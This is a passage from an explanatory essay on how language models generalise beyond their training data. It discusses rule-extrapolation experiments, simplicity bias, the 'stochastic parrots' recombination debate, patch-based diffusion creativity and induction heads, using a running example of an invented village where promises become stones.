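Whether 43.7 per cent is impressive depends on the baseline. Of the 256 eight-letter openings, 251 cannot begin a string in the language, and 69 of those already have four of each letter, so a program that always stopped without adding a letter would score 27 per cent. Reizinger and colleagues instead put chance at zero, the score of their untrained networks.

The best of the 20 runs scored 62.9 per cent, which is also the share of impossible openings with at least as many a's as b's (158 out of 251). The match may be a coincidence, but one would expect this score from a network that adds missing b's and never writes an a after a b. When an opening has more b's than a's, a network has to break one of the two rules, and the training texts don't determine which.

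Two networks can give the same probabilities to every text and still have different parameters. Reizinger and colleagues point out that if a developer fine-tunes both on the same dialogues to make chatbots, the chatbots may behave differently.

### Other languages and other networks

In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of test on five types of network, using six artificial languages. The networks were the Transformer, a simple linear model, the LSTM, its successor the xLSTM, and Mamba, a newer design. The LSTM and xLSTM read a text one token at a time and update a memory, and Mamba also carries a running state. Each language combines two rules, and each test opening breaks one of them. The table shows the percentage of completed texts that kept the other rule.

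| Language | Rule still possible to keep | Random letters | Transformer | Best other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50 | 45 | 86 (LSTM) |
| Some b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50 | 7 | 100 (LSTM, xLSTM) |
| aⁿbⁿ | Equal numbers | 15 | 66 | 44 (xLSTM) |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Equal numbers | 0.3 | 19 | 12 (xLSTM) |
| Round and square brackets, properly nested | Square brackets nested | 13 | 98 | 69 (xLSTM) |
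| Round and square brackets, paired but free to cross | Square brackets paired | 13 | 98 | 100 (LSTM) |

The Transformer was best or nearly best on four languages. It did worse than choosing letters at random on the two that require telling whether the number of a's is even or odd, a known weakness of Transformers. Making the model larger didn't help.

More surprisingly, the Transformer also failed at the first language when the openings were ordinary. It followed the even-number rule 39 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the LSTM, although their test losses were almost the same (0.277 and 0.276). This is probably because the rule only affects where a text may end, so ignoring it barely raises a loss averaged over many letters. A model can therefore have a low loss and still fail seriously, even close to its training data.

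These scores are somewhat flattering, because the study reports the highest accuracy that each network reached during training. They also depend on always choosing the most probable letter. When the researchers drew letters at random instead, as chatbots usually draw tokens, the LSTM did best overall. (Fourteen people who tried two of the languages after seeing three examples of each beat chance but did worse than the best network.)

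All five networks learned from the same texts, so where two of them reached the same loss but behaved differently, the difference must have come from the design of the network or the way it was trained. This influence is usually called inductive bias, meaning whatever leads a learning method to one solution among several that fit the data equally well.

Some of the same researchers later studied chess. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters to choose moves in about half a billion positions. They first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on the same colour of square.

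All the model's moves were legal on familiar test boards. On most kinds of unfamiliar board, at least 96 per cent were legal, and on boards with up to fifteen white knights, 90 per cent were. The quality of the moves fell much more. The model chose the move that the chess program Stockfish rated best 56 per cent of the time on ordinary boards, 30 per cent on boards with extra pieces, and 2 per cent on boards with many knights, where several moves may be about equally good. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the model came third out of six at standard chess. It came last against similar opponents at Horde, a variant where White has 36 pawns and no king.

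It helps that a third queen moves just like the first two. But finding a legal move differs from finding a good one, much as applying a story's rule differs from planning a novel.

Tests of this kind are harder to design for models of ordinary language, but *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) comes close. One prompt presented pairs of letters that are rare in normal text as the building blocks of a new language, and asked for a story of about twenty sentences in it. Another prompt only included the pairs. In most models, the first prompt led to clearly more use of the rare pairs, so their presence in the prompt doesn't explain the whole effect. It explains part of the effect in all five models, and in one analysis the two prompts' effects on Llama did not reliably differ. The measure counts letter pairs, so it doesn't show whether the stories made sense.

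### Does ordinary text close the gap?

Nearly every string of tokens has some probability of occurring in natural text, unlike in aⁿbⁿ, because people write typos, riddles, nonsense verse and stories about talking furniture. This seems to help, since unlimited data would then determine how a perfect model continues any opening, as Reizinger and colleagues accept.

Real models aren't perfect, though, and even a small imperfection brings the problem back. No part of the total divergence can be negative, so a model with a total divergence of ε only has to satisfy K ≤ ε/δ on openings of probability δ. Even if a model came within 0.01 nats per text of the true distribution, which is probably far closer than any real model comes, K could still be as high as ten million nats for openings with a probability of 10⁻⁹, so the bound rules out practically nothing.

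Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start with a distribution p that has this ability on prompts made of n solved examples and a question. They define a second distribution, q, that equals p except in the answers to these questions, where q makes p's second most probable answer slightly more probable than its first. Prompts with many examples are rare under p, so the divergence between p and q is at most about cⁿ log 2, where c is a number below 1 that depends on p. With c = 0.5 and 30 examples, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. So q predicts text practically as well as p, but its most probable answer to every such question is wrong.

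A better reason to expect natural text to help is that a network uses the same parameters for the village of promise-stones as for the many training stories about debts, vows, curses and burdens. A network that kept count everywhere except in the village would have to treat the village as a special case. In the aⁿbⁿ experiment, the score fell to zero only with bad examples.

I find no fault with this reply as far as it goes, but it no longer relies on low loss.

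 It assumes that training prefers networks without needless exceptions, and it is only as good as the evidence for that preference.

### A preference for simple solutions

A very small example shows such a preference exactly. A program predicts a number as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on one example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and the answer 5. The weights (1, 2) fit this example, but so do (5, 0) and infinitely many other pairs. These pairs can give different predictions for new inputs. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, (1, 2) predicts 1 and (5, 0) predicts 5. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent, the standard training method, always ends at (1, 2), the pair with the smallest sum of squares of all those that fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit in every linear model of this type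 with at least as many inputs as examples.

For large networks the evidence is less direct. Reizinger and colleagues list several findings, many of them from simplified models. Networks with random parameters tend to compute functions whose outputs compress well. Networks in training seem to learn roughly linear functions first and more complicated ones later. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that a preference for small parameters is also a strong preference for functions that a short program can compute.

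Mészáros and colleagues, in their study of the six languages, ask what an ideal learner would do with an impossible opening. They adapt a theory that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, in which the learner considers every explanation of the data that a computer program can express. Here, an explanation is a complete set of rules for continuing texts, including texts that never occur. After the learner has seen data D, explanation i has a weight proportional to

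2^(−ℓᵢ) · pᵢ(D),

where ℓᵢ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the explanation and pᵢ(D) is the probability that it gives to the data. The learner's prediction is the weighted average of all the explanations' predictions.

Suppose two explanations give the data the same probability, but one needs a program ten bits longer. The longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight, and more data of the same kind will never change that ratio. Such data can eliminate explanations that predict it badly, but the relative weights of those that predict it equally well depend on their simplicity.

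No computer can carry out this procedure in full, so it is an ideal, not a description of what networks do. The order in which the Transformer learned the rules of aⁿbⁿ fits this ideal. It first learned that a's come before b's, and only later that their numbers match, a rule that probably takes a longer program. Mészáros and colleagues conjecture that a learner closer to the ideal would also be better at following one rule when the opening of a string breaks the other.

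### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and so does the simplicity of an explanation. By the invariance theorem, switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two. But Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that for any particular text, a suitable choice of languages can make the difference arbitrarily large. For example, someone could design a language in which a single letter means "continue every story sensibly, except that promise-stones multiply at random".

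The program with two weights has the same problem. If its second input is recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, the example becomes x₁ = 1, x₂ = 20, still with the answer 5. The smallest weights that fit are now about 0.012 and 0.249. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the prediction falls from 1 to 0.012, although only the units have changed.

Even for aⁿbⁿ, it is hard to say which explanation is simplest. One program could keep a running balance of a's and b's and end the text when the balance reaches zero. Another could count the a's at the start and write the same number of b's. Neither program is obviously shorter, and both produce exactly the texts of the language, but they continue abaa differently. The first adds two b's, while the second stops at once because the single a at the start is already matched by a b.

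Sterkenburg and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that nobody has proved a link between the simplicity of an individual model and good predictions. The classical theorems concern the range of functions that a method can choose from. A theorem in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) may look like a counterexample. If a rule with a description of b bits fits n independent examples perfectly, then with confidence 1 − α its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

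(b ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / n.

For a rule of 1,000 bits, a million examples and 99 per cent confidence, the limit on the error rate is 0.07 per cent. But the proof depends on how few rules have short descriptions, which makes it unlikely that a bad one among them would fit all the examples by luck. This holds for any description language, however odd, if it was chosen before looking at the data. The theorem also covers only new examples from the same distribution, so it gives no guarantee about the village.

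### When the shortcut is simpler

A preference for simplicity can even favour the wrong rule. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a learner must recognise strings that consist of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s. It is given the right answer for every string of up to four digits, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept only 01 and 0011" fits all the examples and may well be shorter than a rule that counts the digits. If so, a learner that prefers short rules would choose it and wrongly reject 000111.

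Such lists get longer as the data become more varied. Writing out all the qualifying strings with up to m zeros takes m(m + 1) digits, which is 6 for m = 2 but 16,512 for m = 128. If the counting rule takes 500 bits, it is shorter than the list from m = 22 onwards. Web text is so varied that a list of stored answers would be far longer than almost any general rule.

Variety helps less against a shortcut that works throughout the collection. When Yang and colleagues planted six such shortcuts in the written-out steps of arithmetic problems, Transformers that could see all the steps solved nearly every problem while the shortcuts worked, but at most 15 per cent once they stopped working. Fiction may contain similar shortcuts. Most stories about a debt have only one debt, and paying it sets the hero free. A model could predict nearly all of these stories correctly with the rule "payment ends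 the burden", which is simpler than keeping count. In the village, a model using this rule would make all three of Ines's stones vanish when she mends the ladder.

A story that gets the stones right is therefore evidence about the training texts and the inductive bias together. The texts have to contain enough counting, owing and promising to learn from, and the network and its training have to favour a solution that carries over to promise-stones. Low training loss does not guarantee either condition. The fourth step of the argument explains the story's success by the structure the model extracted from its texts, but the inductive bias is also part of the explanation.

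Developers can change that method without changing the texts. For example, Cen and colleagues found that randomly changing prompts consistently improved predictions for unseen sequences, while predictions for familiar ones remained competitive.

Testing which solution a chatbot has learned requires a request for which the possible solutions give different results. If Ines makes one promise and keeps it, counting and the shortcut both leave her with no stones, so even a flawless story doesn't show which one the chatbot learned. If she makes three promises and keeps one, only counting leaves her with two stones.

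## Whether recombined fragments could be enough

With enough stored pieces of text, a model might join a phrase from a folk tale, a sentence from a novel about debt and a scene from a family quarrel into something new and passable, even if nothing in the program covers the whole story. This possibility challenges the third step of the argument from fiction, which is that stored text cannot make a story about promise-stones coherent because no stored text contains the story's facts.

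Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave this idea its best-known form in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" (the words themselves, as opposed to what they stand for) from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". They accept that Transformers take in far more context than older programs, which usually predicted each word from five or fewer, and that the output can look coherent over whole paragraphs. But they argue that it only seems coherent, because people understand each other by working out beliefs and intentions, and habitually do the same with text that nobody meant. In the later *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender explains that the phrase was meant to make vivid what these models do when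 people use them to produce text, and denies ever having said "AI is a stochastic parrot".

The claim that no intention lies behind the text is separate from the claim that the program stitches together sequences it has seen, and one could be true without the other. A pocket calculator, for example, has no intentions but correctly answers sums that nobody has done before. A generous reader can take a missing stone for a plot twist but can't turn two stones into three. The argument from fiction can therefore leave intentions aside, but it must answer the claim about stitching.

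### Chains of words

A Markov text generator is the simplest program that fits the description. In its plainest version it looks only at the last word, and picks the next one from the words that followed it in the training texts:

P(next word | last word) = count(last word, next word) / count(last word).

Suppose the training texts are "Bees keep warm" and "Sisters keep promises". After "keep", the generator picks "warm" or "promises" with equal probability, so it writes four sentences equally often. Two are copies of the training texts. The other two are "Sisters keep warm", which makes sense, and "Bees keep promises", which doesn't. Both word pairs in "Bees keep promises" occur in the training texts, but the bees are connected to the promises only through "keep", which occurs in both texts. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point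 out that the first and last words are connected only through the verb even when such a generator gets a sentence right. If it writes "Shakespeare wrote plays", the first word has affected the last only through "wrote".

If the generator chooses each word based on the last two, it can no longer produce the nonsense, because only "warm" can follow "Bees keep". But it can no longer produce the sensible new sentence either. Larger collections have the same trade-off at greater lengths. With a short window, the generator produces new but incoherent text, and lengthening the window makes the text coherent only because more of it is copied. Anyone who thinks the story of Ines is made of recombined fragments has to explain how a program can avoid this trade-off.

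### Matching the longest passage on record

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) took this kind of program about as far as it can go. Infini-gram finds the longest stretch of text at the end of the prompt that also occurs in its collection, counts which tokens follow it there, and uses the proportions as probabilities. It resembles Bottou and Schölkopf's paper-tape apparatus, but it uses a real collection and drops the earliest words where the apparatus would stop. Its index sorts every position in the collection by the text that begins there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. Counting a phrase typically takes less than 20 milliseconds, and the indexes together cover five trillion tokens.

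Liu and colleagues tested infini-gram on human documents, using a collection of 360 billion tokens from which they had removed overlapping texts. They counted a prediction as correct if the true next token got a probability above one half. Infini-gram was correct 47 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for a program limited to 5-grams. When the matching stretch was at least 15 tokens long, it was correct more than 75 per cent of the time, but the median match was only six tokens. Infini-gram was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names. Mixing its probabilities with those of neural models improved the neural models' predictions, even for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

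The mixture was less successful at writing open-ended text. In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues found that it might even do harm, because infini-gram sometimes contributed a completely irrelevant token and the text then digressed. They leave the matter to further research, but the method suggests a reason. In the prediction test, a wrong guess affects the score for only one token, because the next prediction is still based on the human author's text, but when the program writes, its later predictions are based partly on the wrong guess.

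Suppose the story has reached "Ines had mended the ladder, and now she was carrying". The longest match in the collection might be "and now she was carrying", followed there by "his child". The next matches would then come from romances, and the stones would disappear from the story. A six-token match is also too short to include the promises that determine how many stones there should be.

Fragments can be more flexible than this. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used rules that take up to seven preceding tokens and either keep each one, ignore it or replace it with a wildcard. One rule might count what follows "she", then any word, then "the". Nguyen compared these rules with a small Transformer trained on TinyStories. For 78 per cent of the tokens in new stories, the best-fitting rule and the Transformer had the same top prediction. On Wikipedia, the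 figure was 68 per cent.

This is high agreement for such simple rules, but it overstates how much they explain. Nguyen picked the best rule for each token after seeing the Transformer's prediction, and with 378 rules to choose from, some will agree by luck. A single fixed rule, which used the longest match of up to seven tokens, agreed only 57 per cent of the time. Nguyen therefore calls the result a description rather than an explanation, since it doesn't predict which rule will fit. The test stories averaged about 220 tokens, so even the best rules disagreed with the Transformer nearly fifty times per story. A story's consistency may depend on a few such tokens, like the "two" in "two stones".

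### Pictures made of patches

Recombined fragments explain the new output of some image generators very well. Diffusion models learn to remove noise that developers added to training pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

A perfect noise remover would only copy. Its best guess at the clean picture is a weighted average of the training pictures, where picture i has a weight proportional to

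exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²).

Here dᵢ is the distance between the noisy picture and training picture i (scaled to match), and σ is the amount of noise. Suppose the two nearest pictures have squared distances of 10 and 12. The nearer one gets 2.7 times the weight of the other at σ = 1 and about 70 billion times at σ = 0.2, so by the end the average is practically one training picture.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, argue that two properties of convolutional networks, a common type of image network, prevent this. The first is locality: each pixel changes according to a small patch around it. The second is equivariance: the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Equivariance alone would allow only shifted copies of training pictures. With both constraints, the best guess has the same form as before, but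 it compares patches instead of whole pictures. Different parts of the new picture can then end up matching patches from different training pictures, which makes the result a mosaic.

In Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example there are two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and the patches are three pixels by three. The only requirement for a finished picture is that each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Any combination of black and white horizontal bands, each two pixels thick, meets this requirement. A picture 32 pixels high has 16 such bands, so stripes alone give 2¹⁶, or 65,536, acceptable pictures from a training set of two. Kamb told Quanta Magazine that creativity was "automatic" once locality was in place.

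Kamb and Ganguli then ran their formulas and the trained networks from the same starting noise. They first had to measure the networks' patch size, which shrank as the picture took shape. With those sizes, the formulas' pictures matched the networks' with a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96 across two types of network and four sets of small pictures, where 1 would be a perfect match. The formulas also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late stages a patch is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere. Kamb and Ganguli explain the extra fingers that image generators are known for in the same way.

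The theory fits less well when a network has attention, which lets each part of a picture draw on every other part. For one such network the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory of pure copying. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to form a recognisable object from the predicted mosaic. Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to attention in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, and predict that attention makes the whole picture more consistent with itself. Chatbots use transformers, which are built around attention, so the original theory can't be applied to them without changes.

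Researchers also dispute where the locality comes from. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, trace it to the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels in ordinary photographs. A simple linear filter calculated from those correlations predicted trained networks' outputs better than the earlier patch theories did. With centred portraits, the networks' outputs also depended on distant pixels. For example, the output at one eye depended on pixels at the other. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, found that small changes to a network led it to produce very different new images, which were often unrealistic. They conclude that diffusion models succeed only if the network's inductive bias suits the data.

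If Lukoianov and colleagues are right, the size of the pieces depends partly on the training data. Stories contain many connections between distant passages, such as a loan in one chapter and its repayment in another. Training on stories should therefore favour longer-range connections than training on small photographs does, if the network can represent them.

Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, brought the theory closer to text by replacing continuous pixel values with a small vocabulary of tokens. They tested it only on small pictures, and any attention in their networks reached only nearby pixels. With eight possible tokens per pixel, the theory's most likely token matched the network's 92 per cent of the time for three-by-three patches, but only 82 per cent for seven-by-seven patches. The number of possible patches grows from 8⁹, about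 130 million, to 8⁴⁹, about 10⁴⁴, so most large patches, like most long passages of text, have no close match in the training data.

### What a mosaic story would look like

In a story made like these pictures, every sentence would fit its neighbours, but the totals would be wrong, as with the third trouser leg. Ines might have three stones at the ladder and five at the hives, and she might gain a second brother in between.

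All writers make some mistakes of this kind, so a better sign of a mosaic would be how the mistakes depend on the distance between a detail and the scene that needs it. Suppose a program writes with patches of 200 words. If the text gives the number of stones 100 words before a scene that depends on it, the program could get the scene right. If the number last appeared 2,000 words earlier, with no mention in between to carry it from patch to patch, the program could only guess what is typical of such stories. A model that uses the whole story might also make more mistakes as the distance grows, but its accuracy shouldn't drop to the level of guessing once the distance exceeds the length of a patch.

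A program that stitched together small patches and forgot everything before the last page would surely contradict itself far more often than GPT-5 did in the long stories Li, Guo and colleagues tested, according to the counts reported earlier, even if their checker missed half the contradictions. But stitching could also involve large patches. Kamb and Ganguli's networks first used large patches to lay out the picture, then small ones for the detail. Something similar could happen in fiction if a stored plot set the order of events and the program filled in the rest from small patches.

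### Stock plots with new details

Lederman and Mahowald describe a tiny version of such a program. It finds the names in a sentence and replaces each with a random one, so "Shakespeare was born in 1564" might become "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it is grammatical because the original was.

On a larger scale, a model could store a plot with gaps, in which someone takes on a burden, suffers under it, discharges it and is free. Ines, the stones and the ladder would fill the gaps, and the plot would supply a beginning, a middle and an end. This template filling is a more serious rival than the mosaic because it predicts coherence over a whole story. It also fits the finding that models tend to reuse the same plots.

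But a template contains only what its source stories had in common. A model that only fills in templates should drift back towards the usual version when a request departs from those stories. The table shows some changes to the village story that would reveal this drift. Ines starts each scene with three stones.

| Change to the request | Likely result of template filling | Result of following the rule |
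|---|---|---|
| Keeping a promise adds a stone, and breaking one removes a stone | Ines mends the ladder and has two stones | Ines mends the ladder and has four stones |
| Ines writes down her next promise instead of saying it | She gets a fourth stone | She still has three stones |
| Ines promises the same jar of honey to two people | She gets one more stone | She gets two more stones |
| A baker with no part in the plot promises a customer fresh rolls | Nothing happens to the baker | The baker gets a stone |

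The reversed rule is the most useful of these because a researcher can toss a coin for each story to decide whether keeping a promise removes a stone or adds one. A program that always follows the usual plot will be right only when the coin toss matches that plot, so its chance of being right in at least 18 of 20 stories is about one in 5,000. The researcher should also repeat each request with new names and wording, which shouldn't change the number of stones.

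Template filling could plausibly explain how the program handles one reversed rule, since the training texts include tales in which honesty is punished and the program might just pick a different template. This explanation is much less plausible if the researcher combines several rules drawn at random, because the number of combinations soon exceeds the number of plots. The templates would then need gaps for the rules themselves. To fill such a gap correctly, a program has to work out what the new rule implies for every character who turns up, including the baker, so "template filling" would just be another name for the structure inferred in the fourth step.

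### Borrowed meaning and new names

Someone who doubts that models stitch fragments together can still hold that they add nothing of their own to human writing. Lederman and Mahowald use the name *bibliotechnism* for the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and photocopiers, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The view builds on work by the psychologist Alison Gopnik. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original writer did, even if the page fell into the copier by accident.

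New sentences seem to be a problem for this view because they aren't copies of an original. Lederman and Mahowald answer that the words take their meaning from human use, and that they fit together because the training texts were intelligible. A model trained on gibberish would write gibberish. Words drawn at random lack this connection to intelligible text, so they form a sentence only by accident, as wind might in sand.

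This answer doesn't help the stitching theory much. It works only if models are sensitive to a property of whole expressions, and Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the longer sentences that a word-pair generator produces mean anything. All the meaning in the story of Ines could come from human writers even if the model has learned structure that spans the story.

Newly coined names are a harder problem for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training texts if nobody called him that in them.

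Human intentions might supply the reference in some other way, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four:

- **The people who rated answers during fine-tuning.** But base models can probably coin names too.
- **The developers.** A thermometer's maker intends its readings to refer to temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of. But another team could build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are.
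- **The user.** But a randomly generated prompt could, by chance, contain the same request.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising, but it tends to give meaning to too much. If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain, listeners could learn from it, but it still wouldn't be a word.

The problem disappears if models have intentions. Lederman and Mahowald note that some philosophers would already say they do. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. This requires neither consciousness nor any particular internal mechanism. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the simpler reply that the coined names don't refer to anything.

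Whatever the right theory of meaning is, the Robespierre example is weak evidence that the model does more than recombine fragments. The training texts surely describe Robespierre's life many times, so a program could retell it and swap the name. A name for something new is a better test. Suppose the model names the honey merchant Bram in the second scene. No training text gives the number of stones this Bram is carrying, so a correct number in the ninth scene can't come from a stored biography.

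### What is left for fragments to explain

Recombined fragments explain much of what chatbots write. They can account for new wording, sentences that fit their neighbours and, with stock plots added, a conventional story that is coherent throughout. They don't explain how a model gets a count right when the usual plot would give a different number, or how distant passages agree on a fact that the user or the model has just made up.

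More fragments wouldn't fill this gap. Infini-gram can look up any passage in a collection of trillions of tokens, but its contributions can still send a text off course because it lacks a good way to choose among the passages. To explain the story of Ines as stitched fragments, a theory would have to add a way of choosing that depends on who has promised what, under a rule the user has just invented. A program that chose well on that basis would have learned most of what the argument from fiction says language models have learned.

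The evidence that chatbots can do this is still incomplete. The long stories with few contradictions came from ordinary story ideas, so much of their consistency may have come from stock plots. Stories with rules set by coin toss and minor characters like the baker would be a much stricter test.

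## How a network can apply familiar rules to new material

The user's rule about promises doesn't mention a baker, so a program that gives the baker a stone has to apply the rule to someone new. According to the fourth step of the argument from fiction, language models can do this because of structure they extracted from their training texts. This claim is more plausible if networks contain parts that work on any name or word. Researchers have found such parts, and most of them rely on attention, the operation that passes information from one place in a text to another.

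### Attention

A Transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, and its layers update these lists one after another. Each layer contains attention heads, which let the list at one position draw on the lists at earlier positions. From each list, a head computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query stands for the information that a position needs, the key for the kind of information it has, and the value for what it passes on. If qₜ is the query at the current position and kₛ is the key at position s, then position s gets the weight

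a(t, s) = exp(qₜ · kₛ) / Σᵤ exp(qₜ · kᵤ),

where u runs over all positions up to t. The head then adds the weighted average of the values to the current list. For example, if the products for three positions are 4, 1 and 1, the first position gets 91 per cent of the weight. Training determines how each head computes its queries, keys and values.

### Completing a pattern over made-up words

Suppose a story introduces a merchant called Drasp Venny and, 500 words later, reaches "Good morning, Drasp". The next word should be "Venny", although no training text contains this name. Two attention heads in successive layers are enough to produce it. (To keep things simple, treat each name as one token. A real model would probably split it into several and copy them one by one.)

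1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head gives nearly all its weight to the position just before the current one. At "Venny", it therefore adds a record that the preceding token was "Drasp".
2. In the later layer, an induction head computes a query at the second "Drasp". This query matches the key of any position whose record says that "Drasp" came before it, so most of the weight goes to "Venny".
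3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which makes "Venny" the most probable next token.

The two attention heads only need to detect that the second "Drasp" is the same token as the first, which they can do for any token in the vocabulary, whereas a table of word pairs would need an entry for "Drasp Venny". The matrix that writes the record and the matrix that reads it multiply to something close to λI, a multiple of the identity matrix. Comparing token x with a record of token y therefore gives about λ(x · y), which is normally largest when x and y are the same.

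Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads in 2021. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) studied how these heads form in a network with two layers of one head each. Each training sequence contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that appeared twice among random filler, and some tokens were much more common than others. To test the network outside its training distribution, Song and colleagues made all tokens equally common and lengthened the repeated segment to 25 tokens.

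At first the network learned only token frequencies. This helped with familiar sequences but not with unfamiliar ones. After about 2,000 training steps, its errors on both dropped abruptly. At the same time, the directions in which the first head writes information lined up with those from which the second head reads it. A network with only one layer never learned more than token frequencies.

The variety of the training data also mattered. When the repeated segments came from a fixed pool of fewer than 740, the network did not learn to copy unfamiliar sequences within 20,000 training steps. With small pools, it memorised the segments instead.

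### Induction heads in larger models

Song and colleagues then switched off induction heads in eight language models with roughly 7 to 11 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt gave examples of objects with their categories (sport, plant or animal), and the model had to classify another object. In the unfamiliar version, arbitrary symbols replaced the category names. Switching off the 50 strongest induction heads greatly reduced accuracy on this version, much more than switching off 50 random heads did. Switching off the induction heads made little difference on the ordinary version, probably because the models could rely on memorised facts.

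A model can handle the same kind of question differently when the material is new, which is another reason its performance on ordinary text may reveal little about how it handles the village of promise-stones.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has roughly 5,000 attention heads. Removing 250 induction heads reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59 to 1 per cent, while removing 250 random heads reduced it to 50 per cent. Induction heads may matter here because the model has to copy earlier results into later steps of a solution.

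Induction heads are also partly interchangeable. Song and colleagues shuffled the matrices that determine where these heads attend, and the models still copied almost as well. Replacing those matrices with ones from heads that aren't induction heads hurt copying much more. The heads seem to exchange information in a shared format, so one head can often use another's output.

### Roles and fillers

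Copying is not enough for a rule such as "the one who was robbed wants the object back". The sentences "The merchant robbed Ines of a jar" and "Ines robbed the merchant of a jar" contain the same words, but Ines wants the jar back only in the first. The rule concerns three roles, namely robber, victim and object:

robbed(x, y, z) → y wants z back.

The characters and things that occupy a story's roles are called fillers. To apply the rule, a program has to work out who fills which role, draw the conclusion for the role, and then replace the role with its filler. These steps are the same whether the victim is Ines or someone the story introduced a sentence ago. Critics of neural networks, notably the psychologist Gary Marcus, long argued that networks could not do this without built-in machinery for handling symbols.

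Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such machinery in Llama 3 70B, which has none built in. They gave it two complete examples of a pattern and an incomplete third, such as "lamp river lamp", "spoon cloud spoon" and "door green". The pattern here is ABA, so the answer is "door". If the examples had followed the pattern ABB ("lamp river river"), the answer would have been "green". The words were random, so associations between them could not help. The model got 95 per cent right. (Marcus had used such patterns in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants.)

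Yang and colleagues traced the answer through three groups of attention heads. In early layers, what they call symbol abstraction heads connect the last word of each example to the earlier word it repeats. These heads mainly pass on the earlier word's position, so "lamp" and "spoon" both get a label that means roughly "first item". In middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the sequence of labels and predict "first item" again. In late layers, retrieval heads fetch the word with that label, "door", from the unfinished example.

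To test this account, Yang and colleagues copied internal activity from one prompt into another. "Lamp river lamp" (ABA) and "river lamp lamp" (ABB) both end in "lamp", but the last word repeats the first item in ABA and the second in ABB. When the researchers copied the activity of the suspected heads at that word from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt, the model's prediction shifted from "door" towards "green". The word was the same in both prompts, so the activity must have carried its role in the pattern. In a separate test, switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups soon brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. The researchers had to switch off nearly all of the least important heads in the same layers to get this effect.

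Most of the symbolic induction heads were not ordinary induction heads. Across all the model's heads, scores for the two functions correlated at only 0.13. Copying a repeated name and continuing an abstract pattern therefore seem to use different parts of the network.

Yang and colleagues say this machinery is approximate. The labels still contain some information about the particular words, which might explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The task is also far simpler than following a story. In "lamp river lamp", repetition alone determines the roles, but a reader has to know what "robbed" means to tell the victim from the thief.

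### Which training data produces the mechanism

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch to find out what makes these mechanisms appear. Webb also co-wrote the Llama study. Most of the networks had the same design as the smallest GPT-2. Each prompt contained one complete example of ABA or ABB, followed by two words of another.

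Li and Webb measured how strongly a network relied on an abstract role. They averaged its internal activity at the third word over many ABA prompts, did the same for ABB prompts, and used the difference between the averages to replace one role with the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the opposite rule's answer. The table shows how the flip rate changed with the training data.

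| What varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate (%) | More diverse data | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0 | 100,000 or more | 100 |
| Tokens that occur in only one role | All | near 0 | None | 98 |
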